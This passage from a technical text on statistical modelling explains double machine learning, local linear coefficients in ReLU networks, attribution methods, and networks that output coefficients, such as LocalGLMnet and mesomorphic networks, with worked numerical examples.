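Even so, fitting both parts together can give a poor estimate of θ. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) traces the problem to the penalties that keep flexible models from fitting noise, because these penalties also make the estimate of g slightly wrong. Suppose d is 0 or 1 and the estimate of g is too low by 0.1 for everyone. Regressing what remains of y on d, without an intercept, then gives a θ that is too high by 0.1. More data reduce such errors more slowly than they reduce the standard error, so a confidence interval can narrow around the wrong value.

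Their remedy, double machine learning, predicts both y and d from x. Let ℓ(x) be the average of y at a given x, and m(x) the average of d. Averaging the model over all cases with the same x gives ℓ(x) = θm(x) + g(x), because the noise averages zero. Subtracting this from the model removes g:

y − ℓ(x) = θ(d − m(x)) + u

Multiplying both sides by d − m(x) and averaging removes the noise, and therefore

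θ = E[(y − ℓ(x))(d − m(x))] / E[(d − m(x))²]

This is the slope from regressing one set of residuals on the other. If the estimate of ℓ is too low by 0.1 for everyone, the numerator changes by 0.1 times the average of d − m(x), which is zero. More generally, the remaining bias involves only products of estimation errors, as in the intervals of Farrell and colleagues.

The invented flu data from earlier can serve as a test. Without the vaccine, the risk is 20% for the old and 4% for the young, and the vaccine halves both. Since 80% of the old and 20% of the young are vaccinated, the average risk is 12% for the old and 3.6% for the young.

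| Group | Share of people | d − m(x) | Average of y − ℓ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, vaccinated | 40% | 0.2 | −0.020 |
| Old, unvaccinated | 10% | −0.8 | 0.080 |
| Young, vaccinated | 10% | 0.8 | −0.016 |
| Young, unvaccinated | 40% | −0.2 | 0.004 |

Dividing the average product of the residuals, −0.0096, by the average of (d − m(x))², 0.16, gives θ = −0.06, halfway between the effects of −0.10 and −0.02. The raw comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people gave +0.012, which has the wrong sign.

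The method needs variation in d that x does not explain, because without it the denominator is zero. If every old person were vaccinated, d − m(x) would be zero for all of them, and θ would be −0.02, the effect in the young alone. If age determined vaccination in both groups, θ would be 0/0. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for several treatments, which is that no weighted sum of their residuals may be constant.

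The vaccine's effect differs between the age groups, so the partially linear model is wrong here, but θ is still meaningful. Ahrens, Hansen and colleagues (2024) note in *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* that θ is still a positively weighted average of the effects. For a yes-or-no treatment, each group's weight is proportional to its size times p(1−p), where p is the share of the group treated. If 99% of the old had the vaccine, θ would be about −0.025, close to the effect in the young.

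The predictions of y and d for each case must also come from models that were not trained on that case. A network that had memorised y in its training data would leave residuals of zero, and the estimate of θ would be zero whatever the true effect. Analysts therefore use cross-fitting, in which they split the data into parts, predict each part with networks trained on the others, and pool the residuals.

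Cross-fitting doesn't correct for a bad choice of model. In simulations by Ahrens and colleagues with 1,000 cases each, the bias of both a penalised linear regression and a small network depended strongly on the shape of g. A weighted combination of 13 methods had low bias throughout.

Other link functions complicate the derivation, because it averages the model over d, and the average of the log-odds is generally not the log-odds of the average probability. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2020), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Logistic Partially Linear Model*, call this setting substantially harder and refit the full model to get around this.

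For counts, Zhou, Shepherd and Xiang (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning for Count Data*, use log μ = θd + g(x), where exp(θ) is the ratio of expected counts with and without treatment. They train a network in which d bypasses the hidden layers, but discard its coefficient and solve for θ by setting the average of

(d − m*(x))(y − exp(θd + g(x)))

to zero. Here m*(x) is the share of expected events at x that fall on treated patients. If half the patients receive the treatment and it doubles the event rate, m* is 2/3. The method again needs treatment probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1.

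### Three meanings of one coefficient

| | Orthogonalised coefficient | LiD-GLM coefficient | θ from double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Slope in the best linear summary of η | The same, with a limit on the corrections | Weighted average effect of d at fixed x |
| Inputs that have one | All those in the linear part | All | One or a few, chosen in advance |
| Depends on the sample's make-up | Yes, if η is not linear | Yes, if η is not linear | Yes, if the effect of d varies |

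The meanings can conflict even when the model fits perfectly. Suppose young, middle-aged and old people are equally common, and the young and the old each make one more hospital visit than the middle-aged. A treatment has no effect on visits, but 80% of the young and the old receive it, compared with 20% of the middle-aged. A semi-structured model with age and treatment in both parts can learn the true function, which does not depend on treatment. Orthogonalisation then gives treatment a coefficient of 0.56, because treated people make more visits on average and a straight line in age cannot explain the difference. Double machine learning gives 0, since age explains all the variation in visits.

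Replacing the straight line for age with a curve would correct the first answer here, but the analyst would have to know that age needs a curve. Double machine learning also provides a standard error, while Splittgerber and colleagues leave confidence intervals for later work. Double machine learning is therefore the better choice for estimating the effect of a single treatment. An orthogonalised coefficient is more useful for describing a whole fitted model, provided the linear part accounts for most of η.

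## Local coefficients in ReLU networks

A semi-structured model adds a linear term to a network to give the analyst a coefficient. A ReLU network already has coefficients, because it is exactly a linear model around almost every case, but these coefficients can change from one case to the next.

### Deleting the inactive units

A ReLU unit is active at a given case if its weighted sum is positive. Among cases with the same active units, we can delete the inactive units, which return zero, and ignore the activation function in the others. What remains is a stack of linear layers, which collapses into a single linear predictor. Take the network

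f = 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At (1, 0.5) both sums are 0.5, so both units are active and f = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. At (0.5, 1) the second sum is −0.5, and deleting that unit leaves 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2. The two units divide the inputs into four regions:

| Active units | Example | Formula in this region | Local coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 0.5) | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 | (1, 3) |
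| First only | (0.5, 1) | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | (2, 2) |
| Second only | (0.5, 0.2) | −x₁ + x₂ | (−1, 1) |
| Neither | (0.2, 0.3) | 0 | (0, 0) |

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, give the formula for any number of layers. In the notation used earlier for feedforward networks, it is

local coefficients = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} … D₁ W₁

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit of a hidden layer and a 0 for every inactive one, so it removes the inactive units from the product. At (0.5, 1), the output weights are (2, −1) and only the first unit, with input weights (1, 1), is active. The local coefficients are therefore 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2).

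The same calculation without the D's gives Olden's measure. For this network it is (1, 3), which is correct only where both units are active.

The function f is linear around any case not exactly on a boundary, so the local coefficients equal the gradient at that case, which standard network software computes in one step. If the network is a classifier with a sigmoid output, the coefficients are changes in the log-odds, and the network is a logistic regression within each region.

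Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that each region is also convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Once we fix which units are active, every unit's weighted sum is a linear function of the inputs, so the condition that a unit is active or inactive is a linear inequality. The points that satisfy a set of linear inequalities always form a convex region with flat sides.

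### The five properties, region by region

Within one region, each input has a single local coefficient that is the same for all cases, and the inputs do not interact. All three properties can fail across regions. For example, when x₁ is 0.8, its coefficient is −1 at x₂ = 0.1, 1 at x₂ = 0.5 and 2 at x₂ = 0.9, so the effect of x₁ depends on x₂.

The function a network computes determines its local coefficients but not its weights. Rewriting the first term as ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) or reordering the units doesn't change any entry in the table. However, two networks that fit the data equally well can have different local coefficients. The network also provides no standard errors for them.

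A local coefficient gives the correct change in f only for steps that stay inside its linear region. At (0.2, 0.3) both coefficients are 0, but raising x₂ by 1 raises f from 0 to 1. At (1, 0.5) the coefficient of x₂ is 3, but raising x₂ by 1 adds only 2.5 to f, because the second unit switches off halfway through the step.

### How many regions there are, and how large

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit divides the input space along one flat boundary. For n units and d inputs, the largest possible number of regions is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d). With two inputs, this maximum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for two units, as in the table, and 211 for 20 units.

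Deeper networks can have far more. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the maximum can grow exponentially with depth, because a layer can fold its inputs so that different regions give the same output. Whatever the next layer does then happens in all of those regions. A simple case is

g(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5)

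which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying g to its own output gives two peaks instead of one, and each further layer doubles the number again. Ten such layers have 20 units and 1,024 linear pieces between 0 and 1, while a single layer of 20 units has at most 21 pieces on the whole line.

Local coefficients would be nearly useless in such a network. The output stays between 0 and 1, but the slope is always 1,024 or −1,024 and changes sign whenever x moves by about 0.001.

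*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reported that as ordinary deep networks get deeper, their gradients look more and more like white noise, a series of unrelated random values. Two almost identical cases could then have quite different local coefficients. Residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output, reduce this noise considerably. But the analysis covers networks with random initial weights, so it does not show how noisy the gradients are after training.

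Later work suggests that networks like the folding example are rare. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units, whatever the depth. They also trained networks to classify handwritten digits, with a test accuracy of 95% to 98%. The number of regions along a line started close to the number of units and never moved far from there, falling slightly early in training and then rising again. They also found that adding a little random noise to the weights of a folding network removed most of its regions.

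The regions can still be small and numerous. In the same experiments, the average distance from a point to the nearest boundary was between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For three layers of 64 units, that is 0.002 to 0.008, too small a change to see in an image. However, crossing one boundary switches only one unit, which may change the coefficients very little.

The total number of regions also grows quickly with the number of inputs. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, reports that Hanin and Rolnick's second paper bounds the expected number for N units and d inputs, when N exceeds d, by a quantity on the order of (TN)^d/d!, where T depends on the network's parameters. With T = 1, ten inputs and 100 units, this expression equals about 28 trillion.

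### Listing and merging the regions

A dataset occupies only a small fraction of these regions, so an analyst can list just the ones that contain data. Chu and colleagues do this with OpenBox, which runs every training case through the network, records which units are active and computes the coefficients for each new pattern. A network with 22 hidden units, trained on 20,000 points with two inputs, used 266 of about 4.2 million conceivable patterns. Two networks with ten hidden units each, trained on pairs of clothing categories, used 78 and 23 of 1,024.

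OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly, while those of LIME, a popular method that fits a linear surrogate to a model's outputs around one case, were sometimes far off. For about half of the test images, OpenBox also gave the image and its nearest neighbour identical coefficients, because both were in the same region.

Constraining the weights to be sparse and non-negative made the coefficients easier to recognise as parts of a garment. In the network that told coats from pullovers, one region then contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its linear model classified 89.4% of them correctly. Even if that model misclassified the other 126 images, it would be right on 88% of the full set. The logistic regression in the comparison, which is also a linear model, reached only 84.7% on the same 8,000 images. It probably hadn't reached its best fit, so some of the network's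 apparent advantage may not have come from its hidden layers.

Larger networks can divide the data so finely that a list of regions is no help. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on credit data from FICO. The training set's roughly 7,900 cases, each with 35 inputs, fell into 7,423 regions, and 98.2% of these regions contained either one case or only cases with the same outcome. One case cannot determine 35 coefficients, so a region with a single case has coefficients only because all regions share the same weights, and there is little nearby data to check them against.

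The proposed remedy is to merge nearby regions with similar coefficients, add very small groups to larger neighbours, and fit a new GLM to each group. The table shows the number of regions in one trained network, followed by averages over 100 repetitions. MSE is mean squared error.

| Data | Regions before merging | Regions after merging | Test result, network | Test result, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
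| Simulated wave, one input (MSE) | 64 | 10.3 | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Two noisy circles (AUC) | 530 | 9.4 | 0.917 | 0.872 |
| Boston house prices (MSE) | 155 | 4.0 | 0.0074 | 0.0079 |
| FICO credit data (AUC) | 7,423 | 1.6 | 0.800 | 0.805 |

Merging works well when the relationship is close to linear. In one run on the FICO data, only one region remained, so an ordinary logistic regression could replace the network. Merging clearly reduced accuracy on the wave and circles data, where the relationship is strongly curved. Another option is to limit the number of regions during training. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports that a network trained on the circles data with a sparsity constraint had just over ten non-trivial local models.

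Sudjianto and colleagues also applied their method to home loans, using a network with two layers of five units. Merging the regions reduced their number from 62 to three and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. Credit score and loan-to-value ratio mattered most in the largest region, which contained 85% of the cases. In a region where 90% of borrowers defaulted, the most important input was whether the borrower was already behind on payments.

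Each merged region has its own GLM, which provides standard errors and p-values. Sudjianto and colleagues call this interpretation exact, but the new coefficients describe the refitted models rather than the network. The standard errors are probably too small because they treat the regions as fixed in advance, although the same data determined their boundaries.

### From coefficients to contributions

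In a linear model, the natural measure of how much an input contributed to one prediction is βⱼxⱼ, the term that the input adds to η. The simplest counterpart in a network is gradient times input, which multiplies each local coefficient by the value of its input. In the example network, the contributions at (1, 0.5) are 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. They add up to 2.5, but the output is 0.5 because the region's formula also has an intercept of −2.

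Computing an input's contribution from the local gradient fails when the input's effect levels off. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a contribution of zero, although it is the only input and setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline x′ to the case x:

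contribution of xⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the line

In a ReLU network, this is an average of local coefficients, weighted by how much of the line lies in each region. From (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), the first two thirds of the line lie in the region with coefficients (−1, 1) and the last third in the region with (1, 3). The averages are −1/3 and 5/3. Multiplying them by the changes in the inputs, 1 and 0.5, gives contributions of −0.33 and 0.83. Their sum is 0.5, which equals the difference between the outputs at the two ends. For the function that levels off, the contribution at x = 2 is now 1, as it should be.

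The weakness of integrated gradients is that the results depend on the choice of baseline. If we choose (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the contributions for the same case become 0 and −1.5, so x₂ changes from raising the output to lowering it. Contributions in a linear model also depend on the baseline, but its coefficients do not. Here the average coefficient of x₂ changes too, from 1.67 to 3. A black image may be a reasonable baseline for a photograph, but there is no obvious baseline for age or blood pressure.

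### Correcting for suppressor variables

Both methods also assign importance to suppressor variables, which only cancel noise in other inputs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) points out that gradient-based methods reduce to the ordinary coefficients when the model is linear, so they share this problem with the coefficients. Suppose a blood marker has a different normal level in men and women, but the disease it detects is equally common in both. A good model would use sex to adjust the marker, and a doctor who saw a large contribution from sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk.

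For linear models, the remedy was to replace the weights with an activation pattern. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend this to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. It has three steps:

1. Find a linear surrogate for the model near the case, for example with LIME or the gradient. Call its coefficients w.
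2. Compute the surrogate's prediction, ỹ = wᵀx, for the training cases, and give more weight to those near the case of interest.
3. Regress each input on ỹ with these weights. The slopes form an activation pattern for the area around this case.

The paper illustrates this with a version of exclusive-or. Let s₁, s₂ and d be independent, and let the inputs be x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label depends only on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so x₃ is useful only for removing d from the other two inputs. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. The gradient of this product is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1 it is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor x₃ has the largest local coefficient. According to the paper's derivation, the PatternLocal slopes are proportional to (−1, 2, 0).

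This derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, but the method weights cases by how close they are to the one being explained. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d are normal with variance 1, and the weights follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1 centred on that case. The slopes are then proportional to (−1, 3, 2), and with much narrower weights they return to the original gradient, (−1, 2, 3). The correction therefore depends on a wide neighbourhood, where the linear surrogate is inaccurate.

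The example also shows a problem with defining importance as association with the response. The input x₃ alone is unrelated to the label, but so are x₁ and x₂ individually, because exclusive-or depends on their combination. A definition that covers interactions has to consider inputs jointly.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 40,000 simulated images with T-shaped and L-shaped blocks hidden in noise, where the correct pixels are known. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods when the label was an exclusive-or of the two shapes. When the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better, even though they don't use the model.

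Results were weaker on brain scans with artificial lesions. The distance in the table is how far the highlighted importance lies from the true lesions, and the other measure is the share of importance outside them. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Distance, all areas | Outside lesions, all areas | Distance, top areas only | Outside lesions, top areas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
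| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Edge filter (Laplace) | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

When all areas were counted, PatternLocal did worse than integrated gradients and even the edge filter. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to count only areas with an importance above 0.9, and with that threshold PatternLocal had the smallest distance. But 83% of its importance still fell outside the lesions, compared with an average of 54% for integrated gradients, whose results varied widely between scans. PatternLocal is meant to reduce this kind of error, so the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms existing methods does not hold for these scans. The comparison is somewhat uneven because PatternLocal and LIME used patches of pixels that could not match a lesion's outline exactly.

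PatternLocal also needs enough training cases near the one it explains, and each input must represent the same thing in all of them. Brain scans taken from a standard angle meet the second condition, but in ordinary photographs the same pixel may show a face in one picture and the sky in another.

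## Networks that output coefficients

In a ReLU network, an analyst has to work out the local coefficients from the pattern of active units. Some networks output the coefficients directly. The network takes the inputs x of one case and returns an intercept and a coefficient for each input, and the model then computes an ordinary weighted sum:

f(x) = β₀(x) + β₁(x)x₁ + … + βₖ(x)xₖ

An inverse link can turn f(x) into a probability or an expected count. If the network returned the same coefficients for every case, the model would be a GLM.

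In the hospital model, for example, the coefficient of age could be 0.5 + 0.2x₂, where x₂ is 1 for smokers and 0 for non-smokers. A 70-year-old non-smoker then has η = −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, and a 70-year-old smoker has η = −1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.8 = 1.2. Each patient has a single coefficient for age, and the interaction appears as a difference in that coefficient between smokers and non-smokers.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed an early model of this form. They warned that without further constraints it is no more interpretable than any other deep network, because its coefficients can vary in any way the network allows.

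### Reading a LocalGLMnet

Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, developed a version for insurance data. They keep the intercept constant, let a network produce the other coefficients, and give four rules for interpreting them:

- If βⱼ(x) is constant, the input has an ordinary GLM term.
- If βⱼ(x) is zero for every case, the term can be dropped.
- If βⱼ(x) depends only on xⱼ, the input contributes a curve and has no interactions.
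- If βⱼ(x) also depends on another input xₗ, the two interact, and the derivative ∂βⱼ/∂xₗ measures how strongly.

In the hospital example, the derivative of the age coefficient with respect to smoking is 0.2. But the predictions are the same if age has a constant coefficient of 0.5 and smoking has a coefficient of 0.8 + 0.2x₁. The interaction then appears in the smoking coefficient, and age looks like an ordinary GLM term.

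Richman and Wüthrich tested their rules on 100,000 simulated cases with eight inputs and a known function:

μ = ½x₁ − ¼x₂² + ½|x₃| sin(2x₃) + ½x₄x₅ + ⅛x₅²x₆

The last two inputs have no effect, although x₈ has a correlation of 0.5 with x₂. The noise has a variance of 1, so no model can have a mean squared error much below 1. On new data, the LocalGLMnet had an error of 1.005, compared with 1.527 for linear regression and 1.792 for an intercept-only model.

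The coefficients mostly matched the formula. The coefficient of x₁ stayed close to ½, and the coefficient of x₂ was linear in x₂, as a squared term requires. The derivatives showed the interaction between x₄ and x₅ in the coefficients of both inputs. The term with x₅ and x₆ appeared only in the coefficient of x₅, so the plot for x₆ showed no interaction. Richman and Wüthrich note that the model could have assigned this term to either input or split it between them.

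To decide whether a coefficient is close enough to zero, they add a random input that cannot affect the response. In the simulation, this input was x₇, whose coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.046 across cases. At a nominal level of 0.1%, the cut-off was therefore ±3.29 × 0.046 = ±0.15. Only x₈'s coefficients stayed within these limits. The cut-off is a sensible guide but not a significance test in the usual sense, because it is based on variation between cases in one trained network, not between samples.

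An input can also affect the prediction when its own coefficient is zero. If the model represented ½x₄x₅ as (½x₅)x₄, the coefficient of x₅ could be zero even though x₅ changes the coefficient of x₄. Richman and Wüthrich therefore refit the model without the dropped inputs and check that its error does not rise.

They did this with French motor insurance data, using 610,206 policies to train a Poisson model of claim counts and 67,801 to test it:

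| Model | Test deviance (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Intercept only | 25.445 |
| Ordinary network | 23.873 |
| LocalGLMnet | 23.945 |
| LocalGLMnet without two weak inputs | 23.912 |

The LocalGLMnet achieved about 95% of the ordinary network's improvement over the intercept-only model. The comparison leaves out a standard GLM, so it does not show how much accuracy the varying coefficients add. Dropping area code and vehicle power slightly reduced the error. Population density almost determines area code, so removing area code lost little information.

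The derivatives showed that the strongest interaction was between a driver's age and the bonus-malus level, a score that starts at 100 for new drivers and falls with each year without an accident. Young drivers cannot have the lowest scores, so the data do not support the fitted interaction for some combinations of the two inputs.

### Many coefficients for one prediction

Richman and Wüthrich point out that their coefficients are not fully identifiable, because βⱼ(x) = xₗ/xⱼ would turn the term for xⱼ into xₗ. They report that this did not happen in any of their tests. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks Using Local Fidelity Regularization* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such coefficients can be.

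Suppose the response is exactly y = x₁ + 3x₂, which equals 14 at the point (2, 4). The coefficients (1, 3) give 1 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 14, but (7, 0) also gives 7 × 2 + 0 × 4 = 14. Someone who read the second pair would conclude that x₂ has no effect, although its effect is three times that of x₁.

This is not limited to one point. The coefficients

β₁(x) = 1 + 1.5x₂ and β₂(x) = 3 − 1.5x₁

give the correct prediction everywhere, because the added terms, 1.5x₂x₁ and −1.5x₁x₂, cancel. At (2, 4) they equal 7 and 0. They are also simple, smooth functions that a network can easily produce. More data would not help to rule them out, since each case supplies one equation for the prediction but the model has at least two coefficients to choose.

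### When a coefficient equals an effect

The effect of a small change in xⱼ is the slope of f. Raising xⱼ changes the term βⱼ(x)xⱼ directly, but it can also change every coefficient. By the product rule,

∂f/∂xⱼ = βⱼ(x) + Σₗ xₗ ∂βₗ/∂xⱼ

The sum includes the intercept, with x₀ = 1. For the misleading coefficients at (2, 4), the slope in x₁ is 7 + 4 × (−1.5) = 1, and the slope in x₂ is 0 + 2 × 1.5 = 3. The formula recovers the true effects only by adding terms that are not visible in the coefficients themselves.

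A coefficient therefore equals the effect when the sum is zero. This happens if no coefficient changes with xⱼ near the case in question, or if the changes cancel.

Even a sensible coefficient can differ from the effect of a small increase in its input. In Richman and Wüthrich's simulation, the natural coefficient for the term −¼x₂² is −¼x₂, which is −0.5 at x₂ = 2. The slope there is −½x₂ = −1, twice as steep. The coefficient is the average slope between 0 and 2, so it correctly describes what x₂ contributes compared with a value of zero.

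A varying intercept allows the coefficient to equal the slope. The same curve can be written as ¼x₂² + (−½x₂)x₂, where the first term is the intercept. At x₂ = 2, the intercept is 1 and the coefficient is −1, which are the intercept and slope of the curve's tangent line at that point.

### Mesomorphic networks

In *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024) let the intercept vary too. They call their networks mesomorphic, a word from chemistry for an intermediate state of matter, because the models are deep but use a linear rule for each case. A classifier has a separate set of coefficients for each category.

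On 35 classification datasets, these networks ranked significantly above logistic regression and decision trees. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of CatBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, or of an ordinary network with the same structure. So letting a network output coefficients seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all.

The evidence on interpretation is weaker. Kadra and colleagues measure an input's contribution as its coefficient times its value, reasoning that setting the input to zero would remove this amount from the prediction. That is true only if the coefficients stay the same when the input changes. With the misleading coefficients above, x₂ contributes 0 at (2, 4) by this measure, but setting x₂ to zero lowers the prediction from 14 to 2.

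They also tested whether the rule for one case works for its neighbours, using points that form two interlocking half-moons. Each rule correctly classified 84% of the ten nearest points from each class and 77% of the nearest 200. The rules therefore carry some information about the surrounding area, but they misclassify about one in six of even the closest points.

Training also includes a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which should keep explanations short. Hammer and colleagues argue that it makes misleading coefficients more likely. In their example, where the input is (2, 4), the true coefficients (1, 3) predict 14 and have a penalty of 4. The coefficients (7, 0) also predict 14 and have a higher penalty of 7, but (0, 3.5) give the same prediction with a penalty of only 3.5. For a given prediction, the penalty is smallest when only the input with the largest absolute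 value has a nonzero coefficient. The intercept counts as an input of 1, so if all the other inputs lie between −1 and 1, the penalty is smallest when the intercept alone produces the prediction.

This fits what Hammer and colleagues found in a simulation with y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus noise. In the one test case they looked at, x₁ = −0.095 and x₂ = −0.333, so the true effects are 1 + x₂ = 0.667 for x₁ and 1 + x₁ = 0.905 for x₂.

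| | True value | Original network | With fidelity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on test data | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Effect of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Effect of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |

The original network predicts almost as well as possible, yet its coefficients suggest that neither input matters. Its prediction for this case, 0.590, nearly equals its intercept, 0.593.

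The table shows one case and one training run with a fully connected network. With a residual network, the original method gave effects of 0.488 and 0.702, which are too small but not absurd. The size of the error in the coefficients therefore depends on the network that produces them.

### Penalties that tie coefficients to effects

The most direct remedy, used in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining networks, is to penalise the difference between the coefficients and the slopes of f during training. At (2, 4), the penalty would be large because the misleading coefficients (7, 0) differ from the slopes (1, 3) by 6 and −3. If the intercept is constant, however, a smooth function can make the penalty zero everywhere only by being linear, so a strong penalty reduces accuracy.

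For images, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola apply the coefficients to a few learned concepts, such as types of pen stroke, because single pixels mean little. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) found that small changes to an image could alter these concepts, and hence the explanation, without changing the prediction. Stable coefficients are therefore not enough to keep the explanation stable.

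Hammer and colleagues consider slopes too noisy and too expensive to compute during training. Their fidelity penalty checks each rule at nearby points instead:

1. Pick a neighbour of the case from the same class, or with a similar response.
2. Choose a random point on the line between the two.
3. Compute the network's prediction at that point, using the coefficients for that point.
4. Compute a second prediction there using the coefficients of the original case.
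5. Add the squared difference, averaged over several such points, to the loss.

Suppose the neighbour of (2, 4) is (4, 4) and the random point is (3, 4). The correct prediction there is 15. The rule (7, 0) predicts 21, which gives a penalty of 36. The rule (1, 3) predicts 15, so it has no penalty.

But the neighbours have to differ in the right directions. If x₂ is always twice x₁ in the data, the neighbour might be (4, 8) and the random point (3, 6). Both rules then predict 21, so the penalty is the same for both. Collinear inputs cause the same problem in ordinary regression.

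In a benchmark with simulated data, Hammer and colleagues used mean squared error to measure how accurately the coefficients predicted the model's response to small changes.

| Network producing the coefficients | Smooth curves, original | Smooth curves, with penalty | Steps, original | Steps, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.30 | 0.09 | 3.95 | 0.13 |
| Fully connected network | 1.15 | 0.37 | 4.47 | 3.45 |
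| FT-Transformer | 0.70 | 0.28 | 19.11 | 3.61 |
| Network of soft decision trees | 0.84 | 0.55 | 3.12 | 2.34 |

The penalty reduced the error every time, but the error reached the very low value of 0.13 for step functions only with the residual network. The error measure also favours the method somewhat, since it is close to what the penalty minimises. On measures that only rank the inputs by importance, the penalty usually made little difference.

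Results on real data are less favourable. On seven datasets, the average AUC was 0.808 for the original mesomorphic network and 0.818 with the penalty, compared with 0.829 for CatBoost. Hammer and colleagues call this competitive, but ordinary logistic regression scored 0.820. On data like these, logistic regression would give equally good predictions on average, and its coefficients are the same for everyone and come with standard errors.

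The penalty's strength also needs careful tuning. On two datasets with 800 and 1,636 inputs, the strength chosen on validation data clearly reduced accuracy on test data.

An older method limits the size of the changes. *A Locally Adaptive Interpretable Regression* (Munkhdalai, Munkhdalai and Ryu, 2020) fits a linear regression, then lets a network shift each coefficient by a number of standard errors that depends on the case. In the earlier insurance example, the coefficient for children was $476 with a standard error of $138, so a shift of 1.96 standard errors would raise it to $746 for a particular person.

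This had considerably lower error than linear regression on several datasets, for example 5.0 instead of 10.7 for the strength of concrete. But a standard error measures uncertainty about one shared coefficient, not how much the effect differs between people. With 100 times as much data, the standard error would be about a tenth as large, so the coefficients could hardly adapt even if the true effects varied widely.

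### Linear rules guided by a tabular foundation model

The coefficients in all these models are somewhat arbitrary because a network sets them. A different approach uses a network to select similar cases, then estimates the coefficients from those cases by regression. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) does this with the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients. It fits a separate model for each case, using a learned measure of similarity.

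Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance to make predictions for new tables. It receives the labelled rows of a table together with a new case and predicts the outcome without further training. Their method, TICL³, has four steps:

1. The foundation model predicts the class probabilities of every training row, without access to that row's own label.
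2. A linear regression with a penalty on the coefficients approximates these probabilities for the whole dataset.
3. For a new case, the method finds the 400 training rows whose internal representations in the foundation model are most similar, and fits a second regression to the errors of the first one on these rows.
4. The two sets of coefficients are added to give the rule for this case.

If the shared coefficient of an input is 0.10 and the local correction is 0.05, the input's coefficient for this case is 0.15. The rule gives a score for each class. The method limits each score to between 0 and 1 and rescales the scores to add up to 1. The coefficients are therefore on the scale of probabilities, not log-odds.

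Once the neighbours are fixed, the penalised regression has a single solution, so it cannot freely exchange (1, 3) for (7, 0) as a network can. The penalty still shrinks the coefficients and affects how the regression divides an effect among correlated inputs.

Eisenberg and colleagues ran 386 evaluations from four collections of datasets, with at most 1,600 training rows in each. TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of the evaluations. On the 69 datasets of one collection, accuracy was 87.2% for the foundation model, 85.6% for TICL³, 84.9% for CatBoost and 76.4% for logistic regression.

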